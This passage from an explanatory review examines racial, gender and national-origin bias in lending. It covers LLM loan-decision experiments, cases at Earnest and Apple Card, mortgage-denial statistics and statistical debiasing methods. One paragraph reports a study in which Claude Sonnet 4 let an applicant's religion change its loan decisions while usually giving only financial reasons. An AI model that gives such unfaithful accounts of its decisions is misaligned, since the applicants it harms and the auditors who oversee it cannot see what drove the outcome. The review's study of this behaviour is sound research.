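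Tripathy and Buckmann found that a model can carry information about race without acting on it. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no significant racial gap in approvals. The names still produced a difference in the model's activations that grew through most of its layers. When the researchers multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40 and added it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. No real name would produce such a large change, so the experiment shows that the information could affect decisions, not that it normally does. The researchers also had a second LLM repeatedly reword the prompt, which produced significant bias against applicants with Black names without openly asking for it. A lender that tests one prompt and later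 edits it therefore can't assume that the result still holds.

### Disparities in the reasons for denial

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the racial makeup of the neighborhood, a signal that can appear in real mortgage data. They started with applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all for homes in census tracts with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They paired each application with a version that kept the applicant's finances the same but placed the home in a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. They gave the 8,373 pairs to four small open models under four sets of instructions, for 267,936 evaluations in all.

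Without any instruction about bias, three of the four models denied the minority-tract version of an application clearly more often than the white-tract version. The widest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when they were moved to a white tract. Mistral 7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate.

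The models also had to choose reasons for denial from the nine standard codes that mortgage lenders report, such as debt, credit history and collateral. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons given when a model denied both versions of an application. Mistral, which looked fair on denials, gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic-tract applicants in New York and 2.56 for the white-tract versions. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract applicants and 7.7% of the white-tract versions. A finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often in minority tracts, although the prompt contained no information about applicants' credit.

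US lenders must by law give reasons for a denial, which tell people what to fix before applying again. Someone denied for "Other" learns nothing useful and has nothing to dispute. The models' codes also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly. The match score was the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on either, so a lender citing only debt and a model citing debt, collateral and "Other" would score one in three. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 and were usually slightly lower for minority tracts. The low scores suggest that the models were not simply copying the lenders' reasoning.

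An LLM generates its stated reason for a decision as more text, so that reason may not be what drove the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed, and otherwise gave financial explanations. Auditing stated reasons can therefore reveal unequal treatment of applicants, but it can't establish why a model denied someone.

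Several features of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues may have enlarged the gaps. The public records contain no credit scores, so the models had less financial information and may have given the neighborhood more weight. Lenders had rejected every application in the experiment, and Bowen and colleagues found larger disparities among riskier applicants. The prompt also included tract income, which could differ somewhat between paired tracts, so race may not explain the whole gap.

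### Whether a prompt can fix it

Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. In the first, they told the model to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate, in the second to ignore the neighborhood, and in the third to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
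|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Follow the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap for every model, and some widened it. The instruction to follow the law also made the stated reasons for denial vaguer. When given that instruction, Qwen cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials for Black tracts in Illinois, compared with 41.7% for the white-tract versions of the applications.

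This appears to contradict the finding that one sentence removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Cook and Kazinnik also doubt that prompting works. They argue that race is embedded deep in the models and that an instruction may only hide its influence. However, they report no test of an anti-bias prompt, so only the other two studies have experimental results that disagree.

The difference in models is an obvious explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model, while the four open models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and may follow instructions less reliably. Agarwal and colleagues also put every prompt into one fixed format that three of the models had not been trained on. The unfamiliar format could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular, because they came in the opening system message, whereas Bowen and colleagues placed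 theirs directly before each question.

The way race is signaled probably matters too. A model told to avoid bias might ignore an applicant's race but still treat the percentage of minority residents in the neighborhood as relevant to the value of the house. This would help explain why telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood worked much better than telling it to obey the law, but not why the direct instruction still left a gap of 5.6 points.

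Both the university experiment and the neighborhood experiment tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given a fuller profile with race stated, Mistral had a larger interest rate gap than Llama. On denials by neighborhood, Llama had a gap of 12 points and Mistral had almost none. Which model looks more biased therefore depends on the information it gets about the applicant and the decision it is asked to make, so the difference in models alone may not explain why prompting worked in one study and not in the other.

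The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, an instruction that invoked the law was less effective than the best alternative for most of the models tested. Even the instruction that eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap left 40% of its interest-rate gap. To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same instructions on large and small models, with both direct and indirect signals of race. Until then, a lender can't rely on an anti-bias instruction without testing it on its own model and prompt. The lender should also leave out information the model doesn't need, such as the neighborhood's racial makeup, rather than include it and tell the model to ignore it.

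### Newer models

No published paired test of race and loan approval appears to cover the leading models of 2026. GPT-4 Turbo was still the main model in slides that Bowen and colleagues prepared for a January 2026 conference.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the closest test of loan decisions. They gave seven models, mostly from 2025, up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and looked for influences that the models didn't mention in their reasoning. Every unmentioned gender effect they found favored women, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Every unmentioned racial or ethnic effect favored minorities, by 2 to 6 points, but these appeared in only two of the models. Both results reverse the earlier pattern, but they would still be unequal treatment. Three models also favored applicants described as proficient in English, which could put immigrants at a disadvantage. The test excluded influences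 that the models did mention, and an LLM wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended trait.

Hiring tests also suggest that newer models favor white applicants less than older ones did. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 study of 24,024 pairs of résumés per model, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. The later models in the study showed either no significant gap or a gap of less than one point in favor of Black candidates. Differences in the models' ages could therefore explain the conflicting results on lending, although a model that treats job applicants equally may not treat borrowers equally.

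Models from 2026 can still respond strongly to names in other lending tasks. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that mortgage loan officers ask about bank statements. They inserted deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked which could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits with English sender names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Four models flagged every name written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. Not every flag was a mistake, because a foreign script is some evidence of a foreign sender and the models only had to identify deposits that could be foreign. But they also flagged 46.4% of Spanish and French names, which many Americans have.

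### What lenders use LLMs for

These are all laboratory results, and none of the studies documents a lender that lets an LLM make the final decision on a loan. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use off-the-shelf LLMs for underwriting. Cook and Kazinnik say this isn't standard practice and describe their experiment as a worst case.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy STRATMOR in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for work such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. "AI" in such surveys can include conventional machine learning, so the figures don't measure how many lenders use LLMs, or how many let them influence approvals.

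There is better evidence that LLMs assist the people who decide on loans. Toles and colleagues report that mortgage firms have begun using LLM agents alongside loan officers. The researchers based their test on questions that users had asked a chatbot already in service. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit, so loan officers have reason to check its answers.

Bias in this kind of assistance can affect applicants even if a person makes every decision. Suppose 1,000 applicants with English names and 1,000 with non-English names each have one deposit from a relative who shares their surname. At the rates in the bank statement test, an assistant would flag 157 deposits in the first group and 740 in the second. If the loan officer asks for more documents each time, and 5% of the people asked give up, the lender loses about 8 applicants from the first group and 37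 from the second. Its records would show no extra denials. None of these experiments included a human reviewer, so it is unknown whether loan officers would catch such errors.

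## Claims of bias at real lenders

Regulators and journalists have accused several lenders of bias, mostly over models much simpler than LLMs. The evidence ranges from one company's internal messages to millions of public mortgage records. Even when a disparity is real, critics may be wrong about its cause. Some of what looks like algorithmic bias comes from the people who work alongside the software.

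### Earnest's student loans

Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, details the state's allegations. Earnest denied them and denied breaking any law, and the settlement meant that no court had to decide who was right.

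Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. Staff chose the variables and weights that they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got better rates. According to the attorney general, until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model on approvals and prices. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Staff discussed underwriters' biases in internal messages, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

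In 2019 Earnest, which had been refinancing student loans, began making new ones too. The attorney general alleges that it designed the model for the new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, this is a real case of the problem Tenev simulated with mortgages, in which a model learns from underwriters' decisions rather than borrowers' repayment. Earnest may have done this because a lender has no repayment records for a product it has just launched. But people who refinance have usually finished college and found work, while many new student borrowers have done neither, so even sound refinancing decisions might have been a poor guide to making new loans.

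The attorney general also alleges that a design choice in Earnest's refinancing model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Until September 13, 2017, the model scored applicants partly on their college's cohort default rate. The US Department of Education publishes this rate, which describes how often a college's borrowers default.

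Two graduates who each earn $70,000 and have never missed a payment can get different scores from Earnest's model. If 12% of borrowers from the first graduate's college default and 3% from the second's do, the first graduate gets a worse score because of other borrowers' defaults. Earnest could defend this if the college's default rate still helped to predict default among people with the same income and payment history. The attorney general alleges that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether its variables predicted default.

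Dropping the default rate may not have ended its influence. If some of the decisions that the 2019 model copied were made before September 2017, the model could have learned to mark down students from the same colleges through another feature, such as the college's rank. The settlement bans Earnest from using the default rate or the rank.

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest also automatically denied anyone who did not have at least a green card, before assessing whether they could repay. This rule required no machine learning, but Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition would cover it, as it does the airline booking systems. A lender might worry that a borrower whose visa expires will leave the country and become hard to collect from, but a blanket rule treats a doctor with a long-term visa the same as a visitor about to leave. The attorney general alleges only that the rule created a risk of unequal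 outcomes by national origin, whereas the college variable allegedly did produce unequal outcomes.

Some applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. Employees who denied an application by hand chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out educational variables, so they picked other reasons. An applicant whose college had lowered her score might therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason.

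Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Without testing, a lender has little chance of noticing if a model is biased, though a lack of testing doesn't show that it is. The settlement document gives no approval rates by race and no estimate of how many people lost loans or overpaid, so it is much better evidence of how Earnest made decisions than of how much harm those decisions did.

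### The Apple Card complaints

On November 7, 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns legally belongs to both. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

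The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analyzed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression, a statistical method, to compare outcomes for men and women while holding other recorded characteristics constant. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the investigators found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact.

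The regulator also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank cited lawful factors, such as credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. Many of these people believed that sharing finances entitled them to the same terms as their spouses. But lenders mostly judge individual credit records, and the spouses' records typically differed. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, and in others, one spouse had several credit cards while the other had just one.

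Goldman Sachs did not escape criticism. The regulator faulted its customer service and its lack of transparency. The law required the bank to explain denials but not low limits, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. (A later federal penalty, described in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, was for misleading Apple Card customers about installment plans and refunds, not for bias.)

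### What anecdotes can show

Some stories pointed in the opposite direction from the complaints. A journalist at Fortune (2019) had a credit limit of $20,000 and asked her husband to apply. He got $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical and neither carried any debt.

Suppose 100,000 couples apply for a card, and in 1% of them one spouse gets at least ten times the other's limit, for reasons that have nothing to do with sex. The husband will have the higher limit in about 500 of these couples, and the wife in about 500. If only the couples where the husband has the higher limit complain, the public will hear hundreds of true stories about women with low limits and none about men. More stories from the same self-selected group wouldn't show whether the lender is biased, so an investigator also needs the results for the couples who didn't complain.

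The bank's decision to raise the two wives' limits doesn't prove bias either. The bank might have found a mistake in the original limits or wanted to end the bad publicity. An anecdote can still be a good reason to investigate, especially if the lender can't explain what happened.

The regulator's regression compared men and women with the same credit characteristics, a test that any model blind to sex will tend to pass. It could have detected employees who treated women worse, or a proxy for sex that wasn't among the characteristics it held constant. But it couldn't show whether the bank overestimated women's risk, as Coots and colleagues found another lender did. Checking that would require repayment records, and the regulator reported no comparison of how often men and women repaid.

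It didn't publish the regression estimates, so outsiders can't tell how small a gap the analysis could have detected. Also, New York is not a community property state, so the entrepreneur and his wife were probably not in the sample.

Even if the bank applied the same standard to every credit file, the files could disadvantage some women. A wife who pays half of a mortgage that is only in her husband's name builds no credit history from those payments. If lenders' records leave out wives' payments more often than husbands', that is measurement bias. The regulator warned that credit data can perpetuate past discrimination, but gave no figures on whether husbands or wives more often had less credit history.

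Goldman Sachs briefly let some applicants with thin files, meaning little or no credit history, share their record of buying Apple devices. Those who passed received a limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the program after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate. Additional data helps thin-file applicants only if it improves predictions of who will repay.

### The Markup's analysis of mortgage denials

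Mortgage lenders in the United States must report their applications to the government, which publishes most of the details. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how The Markup, a news organization, used these records to look for racial disparities. The Markup analyzed about 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase mortgages, which have no government insurance. Its regression had 17 variables, including income, debt, loan size and the share of the home's value the applicant wanted to borrow.

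The Markup reported that Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely to be denied a loan as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. It was 2.5 for Black applicants in Chicago.

These figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate how much more likely a denial is. If the chance of denial is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. A white applicant with an 8% chance of denial has odds of about 0.087. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 0.157, which is a 13.5% chance of denial, about 1.7 times as high. The gap between 1.8 and 1.7 is small, but the gap can be huge when denials are common. The Markup also reported that applicants with the heaviest debts were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with light debts. This can't be a ratio of probabilities, because lenders approved about 90% of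 white applicants with lighter debts, and 46 times the remaining 10% would be 460%.

Lenders' more important objection was that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, raised it in *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*. The group also objected to the exclusion of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that helps people with lower scores and small down payments. Martinez replied that the government collects credit scores but does not release them. He added that white applicants were also more successful with FHA loans, getting them about 75% of the time, compared with almost 65% for Black applicants.

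The missing scores are a serious problem because differences in credit scores can look like racial bias. Suppose a lender denies 5% of applicants with scores above 700 and 20% of those below, regardless of race. If 30% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants are below 700, the lender will deny 9.5% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants. A study without credit scores would find that Black applicants were about one and a half times as likely to be denied. Real scores differ in the same direction. Among applicants for the conventional loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and about 35 points higher for white applicants.

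### What credit scores explain

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used the confidential version of the same government records, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the software that most mortgage lenders consult. The main systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages, and to the FHA. These systems can't use an applicant's race or neighborhood, and lenders don't have to follow their recommendations.

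In the working paper version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analyzed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how this gap, in percentage points, shrank as the researchers compared increasingly similar applicants.

| Applicants compared with white applicants | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.0 | 3.1 |
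| With the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Also with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and down payments, at the same lender | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The remaining gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 points. A study of lending in the early 1990s, which also had detailed data on applicants' finances, found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The odds ratio in The Markup's analysis would imply a gap of about 5.5 points for a Black applicant whose white counterpart had an 8% chance of denial. The types of loan each study covered may explain part of the difference, but the missing credit scores probably explain much of it.

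Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining 1 to 2 points overstate how much lenders discriminate. The automated systems use some information that the government records omit, such as an applicant's savings. Among applicants who looked the same in the records, the systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white ones. Since the systems aren't given applicants' race, the Black applicants must have been weaker on average in some way that isn't in the records. But the systems recommended Hispanic and Asian applicants about as often as similar white applicants, so this evidence does little to explain the gaps for those two groups.

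The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps, while the least strict had almost none. One possible explanation is that minority applicants more often fall short on something the records omit, so strict lenders turn more of them away. Another is that strict lenders leave more room for judgment, and their staff use it unfairly. Loans from the stricter lenders performed better, which suggests that at least some of their extra requirements measured risk.

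Such requirements can still be a biased design choice. Lenders often set stricter standards than the automated systems recommend, and Bhutta and colleagues note that these may affect minority applicants more. They also question whether the stricter standards are fully justified when the government bears most of the loss from a default.

### Whether the mortgage algorithms are biased

The Markup blamed algorithms for the disparities. According to a summary by the Online Journalism Awards, it argued that mortgage lenders relied on a credit score, built on data from the 1990s, that favored people with access to traditional credit. It also criticized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for keeping secret how their underwriting software works. But the public records don't include the software's recommendations, so The Markup's regression couldn't separate the effect of the software from that of the lenders'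 staff.

Bhutta and colleagues had the software's recommendations, but they used them as a measure of risk when comparing applicants. If the software were unfairly harsh on Black applicants, comparing people with the same recommendation would hide the unfairness. Their study is good evidence that lenders rarely treat similar applicants differently because of race, but it doesn't show that the software is fair. It also leaves out errors in credit records and any earlier discrimination against applicants, for example at work.

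There is some reason to suspect a design problem. In the period studied, Fannie Mae's software did not factor in whether applicants had paid their rent on time, which is useful evidence about tenants with little credit history. But Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understate Black borrowers' average risk, which makes it less likely that the scores are too harsh on Black applicants as a group, even if they fail to identify many good borrowers.

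### How people affect the gap

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that the remaining gap in approvals shrinks over the course of the month. Black applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely to be approved than similar white applicants at the start of the month, but the gap fell to about zero by the end. Neither the applicants' recorded finances nor the automated recommendations changed in a way that could explain this. If missing risk factors explained all of the remaining gap, it shouldn't vary with the time of month.

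The most likely explanation is that loan officers have monthly targets. The narrowing of the gap was 25% to 35% larger for officers who had recently made few loans, and larger by a similar amount at lenders where underperforming staff left sooner. Black applicants more often had to refile paperwork or correct errors in their credit records, and an officer who needs another loan before the month ends has a stronger reason to help them do so. Loans made to Black borrowers in the last week were also relatively less likely to default, which suggests that lenders were turning away some good applicants earlier in the month.

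Timing might explain part of the pattern. The records give the date a loan closed but not the date the lender approved it. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 applicants in each group and denies five from each group in each half of the month. If 45 white borrowers close in each half, while 40 Black borrowers close in the first half and 50 in the second, the recorded approval rate in the first half will be 90% for white applicants and 89% for Black applicants. The gap will reverse in the second half, even though the lender treated both groups alike. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late explain less than half of the change.

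Lenders' own explanations fit this evidence. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. If loan officers give some applicants less help with their paperwork, the resulting bias comes from how people use an automated system, and changing the software's formula would not remove it.

### Automated and manual underwriting

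*Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) compares applications that lenders ran through an automated system with those they didn't. The detailed results are in *Essays on Banking and Inequality* (Hurtado, 2024) and come from confidential government records for 2018 and 2019. They compare minority applicants with white applicants who had similar finances and loans, at the same bank and with the same loan officer. Approval gaps are in percentage points, and cost gaps are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A negative approval gap means minority applicants were approved less often, and a negative cost gap means they paid less.

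| Group | Approval gap, manual | Approval gap, automated | Cost gap, manual | Cost gap, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −5.4 | −0.2 | −9.0 | +1.2 |
| Black | −5.2 | +0.1 | −6.3 | +1.4 |
| Asian | −4.4 | −1.1 | −8.6 | −2.8 |

The approval gap nearly disappeared for Black and Hispanic applicants when lenders used an automated system. Hurtado and Sakong describe the cost disparities as slightly larger with automation, but minority borrowers paid less than similar white borrowers under manual underwriting. With automation, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid slightly more, while Asian borrowers still paid less. Black borrowers paid an extra 1.4 basis points, or about $28 a year on a $200,000 loan.

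Costs may have changed because manual underwriters were harder on minority applicants and approved only the safest, who qualified for lower rates. This would be the same selection effect that made group F look safer than group E in the earlier example. Automation would then raise minority borrowers' average cost just by letting more of them borrow, and some of the people paying higher rates would otherwise have had no loan.

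Lenders also don't choose at random which applications to automate. If they manually review unusual cases, such as applicants with irregular incomes, the approval gap might be larger in those cases for reasons unrelated to the review method. The results therefore don't prove that automation would close the gap for the same applicants.

Replacing loan officers with officers from minority groups might not close the approval gap. In manual underwriting, the gap was about the same whether or not the officer belonged to the applicant's group, and whether or not the officer appeared to have seen the applicant. This is evidence against the idea that individual officers' prejudice causes most of the gap, though a bank's procedures still could.

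Bhutta and colleagues calculated that if lenders had followed the automated recommendations exactly, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. Automation seems to reduce racial differences in denial rates among applicants with similar finances, but it can't remove disparities that come from differences in finances.

### Prices at online lenders

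Automation may help less with prices. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages for which Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA took on the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set their own charges for this risk, so a lender that charges one borrower more than another who poses the same risk under their rules must have a reason other than default risk.

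Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, especially in neighborhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at over $450 million a year. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at financial technology companies, which rely heavily on algorithms, as at other lenders. For FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019, the gap was smaller at these companies than at other lenders.

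An earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), gave a larger total of $765 million and found that Black and Latino home buyers paid 7.9 basis points more, or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. It suggested that algorithms might charge more where there is less competition, or to people less likely to shop around. This would be the pricing by willingness to pay described earlier, which a lender could do without using race.

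The evidence on approvals is less reliable. In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues found that financial technology companies did not discriminate in approvals, while other lenders did. But Bhutta and colleagues point out that the denial gaps of 7 to 10 points in the 2022 version don't account for applicants' credit scores. In their own data, they found no clear evidence that unexplained gaps were smaller at financial technology companies than at other lenders.

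Other estimates of the price gap are also much smaller. Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid about 1 basis point more than similar white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers about 2 basis points more. Hurtado found gaps close to zero. The studies cover different years and measure cost differently. Hurtado's measure includes upfront fees as well as interest, which matters because borrowers can pay more upfront to get a lower rate.

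Hurtado also compared borrowers at the same bank, which could miss an important source of unequal prices. Suppose one lender charges everyone 6% and another charges everyone 6.5%. If 20% of white borrowers and 60% of Black borrowers use the expensive lender, white borrowers will pay 6.1% on average and Black borrowers 6.3%. A comparison within each lender would find no gap. To decide whether the difference was unfair, an investigator would need to know why Black borrowers used the expensive lender more often. It might have advertised in their neighborhoods, for instance, or the cheaper lender might have turned them away.

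## How bias is found and corrected, and what the law requires

The remedy for a lender's biased model depends on what caused the bias. The table lists the main causes from earlier sections, with a check that can reveal each one and a way to correct it.

| Cause | Possible check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels record prejudiced decisions | Compare the decisions with later repayment | Train on repayment |
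| Credit files are thin | Measure accuracy separately for people with thin files | Add useful data, such as rent payments |
| Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Lend to some people just past the cutoff | Add their repayment records |
| The target is a poor proxy | Compare groups with equal scores on another outcome | Predict something closer to the real goal |
| A fairer model would be about as accurate | Train and compare many models | Use the fairer one |
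| The model is in a new place or has a new purpose | Compare its predictions with local results | Retrain it or limit its use |

Checking a model's accuracy in a new place takes time. Suppose a model predicts an 8% risk of default for one group in a new city, where the true risk is 14%. After 200 loans, the lender would expect 16 defaults and see about 28, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the prediction were correct. After 20 loans, it would expect about two and see about three, which is almost no evidence of an error. A small lender might therefore need years of monitoring to find the error. Until then, it can limit what the model decides, for instance by having a person assess the kinds of applicants who were rare in the training data.

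### Correcting a model statistically

When a lender can't fix the cause of a bias, perhaps because accurate labels don't exist, it can still adjust the training data, the training process or the final decisions.

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. For a case from group $g$ with label $y$, the weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

which is the number of such cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. In the earlier example, loan officers approved 90 of 100 applicants in one group and 70 of 100 equally creditworthy applicants in another. The overall approval rate was 80%, so the lender weights the cases to give each group 80 approvals.

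| Group | Officers' decision | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored | Approve | 90 | 0.89 | 80 |
| Favored | Deny | 10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Disfavored | Approve | 70 | 1.14 | 80 |
| Disfavored | Deny | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Training multiplies the penalty for each wrong prediction by the case's weight, so inferring an applicant's group no longer lowers the model's total penalty. But reweighing doesn't show which of the 30 denials were undeserved.

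Reweighing works less well when the labels are accurate. In the fairness example, 80% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B would repay, but reweighing would make both rates look like 65%. If the features revealed little except an applicant's group, the model would predict a default risk of about 35% for everyone, which is too high for A and too low for B.

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each applicant's group from the main model's output. In each round, the main model predicts default and the adversary guesses the group. The adversary then adjusts itself to guess better, while the main model adjusts itself to predict default better and to make the adversary guess worse. The main model minimizes

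$$L_{\text{default}} - \lambda L_{\text{group}}$$

where each $L$ is an average penalty for wrong predictions and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the group matters. Suppose one version of the main model has a default penalty of 0.300 and leaves the adversary with a penalty of 0.500. Another version predicts slightly worse, at 0.310, but raises the adversary's penalty to 0.680, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 0.250 and 0.242, so training prefers the version that hides the group. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 0.295 and 0.303, and it prefers the more accurate one.

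The lender needs to know each applicant's group only during training, and can afterwards discard the adversary, the model that tries to predict the group from the score. Making the score reveal less about the group tends to equalize approval rates, which worsens calibration if the groups repay at different rates. If the adversary is also given data on who repaid, the method tends to equalize error rates instead.

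A lender can also leave the model alone and adjust its cutoffs. One version, reject-option adjustment, changes decisions only in a narrow band around the cutoff, approving people there from the disadvantaged group and denying the others. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another. The band contains ten people from the first group, each with a 13% risk of default, and ten from the second, each with a 16% risk. Reversing the decisions on these 20 people gives both groups 60 approvals. At the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a repaid loan and $6,000 lost on a default, this costs the lender only $2,100 in expected profit, because it nearly breaks even on everyone in the band. But the lender refuses ten people because of their group and lends to ten riskier people instead, which would be disparate treatment under US law.

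Alcarva tested all three methods on 20,000 loan applications. Reweighing raised a logistic regression's adverse impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 but lowered its AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. Reject-option adjustment raised a neural network's ratio from 0.58 to 0.81 and cut the gap in approvals of good borrowers by about 45%. Adversarial training achieved a similar ratio.

The published figures behind these apparently small costs are inconsistent. The logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often, so the reported ratio of 0.67 would mean approval rates of about 12% and 17%. A model that approved so few people would be wrong about most applicants, since only 15.2% defaulted, yet its reported accuracy was 78.5%. The profit losses that Hardt and colleagues estimated are a better guide to the cost of separate cutoffs. They range from about 6.5% for equal opportunity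 to about 30% for equal approval rates.

### How US lenders test their models

Lenders have tested credit models for discrimination for decades, mostly in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about the practice. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance.

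The team usually starts by deciding how much a model could affect customers. It then checks the features for protected characteristics and close proxies, and asks whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep a green list of acceptable features, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a red list of those they forbid.

Models that approve or price loans are also tested for disparate impact. Common measures include the adverse impact ratio and the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 700 and 680 and the standard deviation is 50, the standardized mean difference is 0.4. Most tests cover only race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics. One engineer explained that lenders believed regulators were satisfied with testing for those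 two.

One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it didn't widen the gap between groups. This test can miss serious problems. The lender that gave everyone in group B a score of 50% would pass, because the prediction exactly matches the group's past default rate.

If a model fails its test, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one. The most common method, called drop-one, is to remove one feature, retrain the model and check the disparity, then repeat this for each feature in turn. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models. In the earlier example, five facts together identify an applicant as a woman with 97% certainty, and any four of them still do so with 94% certainty, so dropping one makes little difference.

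A few lenders search much more widely by training thousands of models with different features and settings, then picking the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Some use demographic data only to compare finished models, which their lawyers accept more readily than using it in training. One engineer's firm used adversarial networks and found them far more effective than drop-one. But most lenders avoid such methods because they fear that using race to correct a model would count as disparate treatment.

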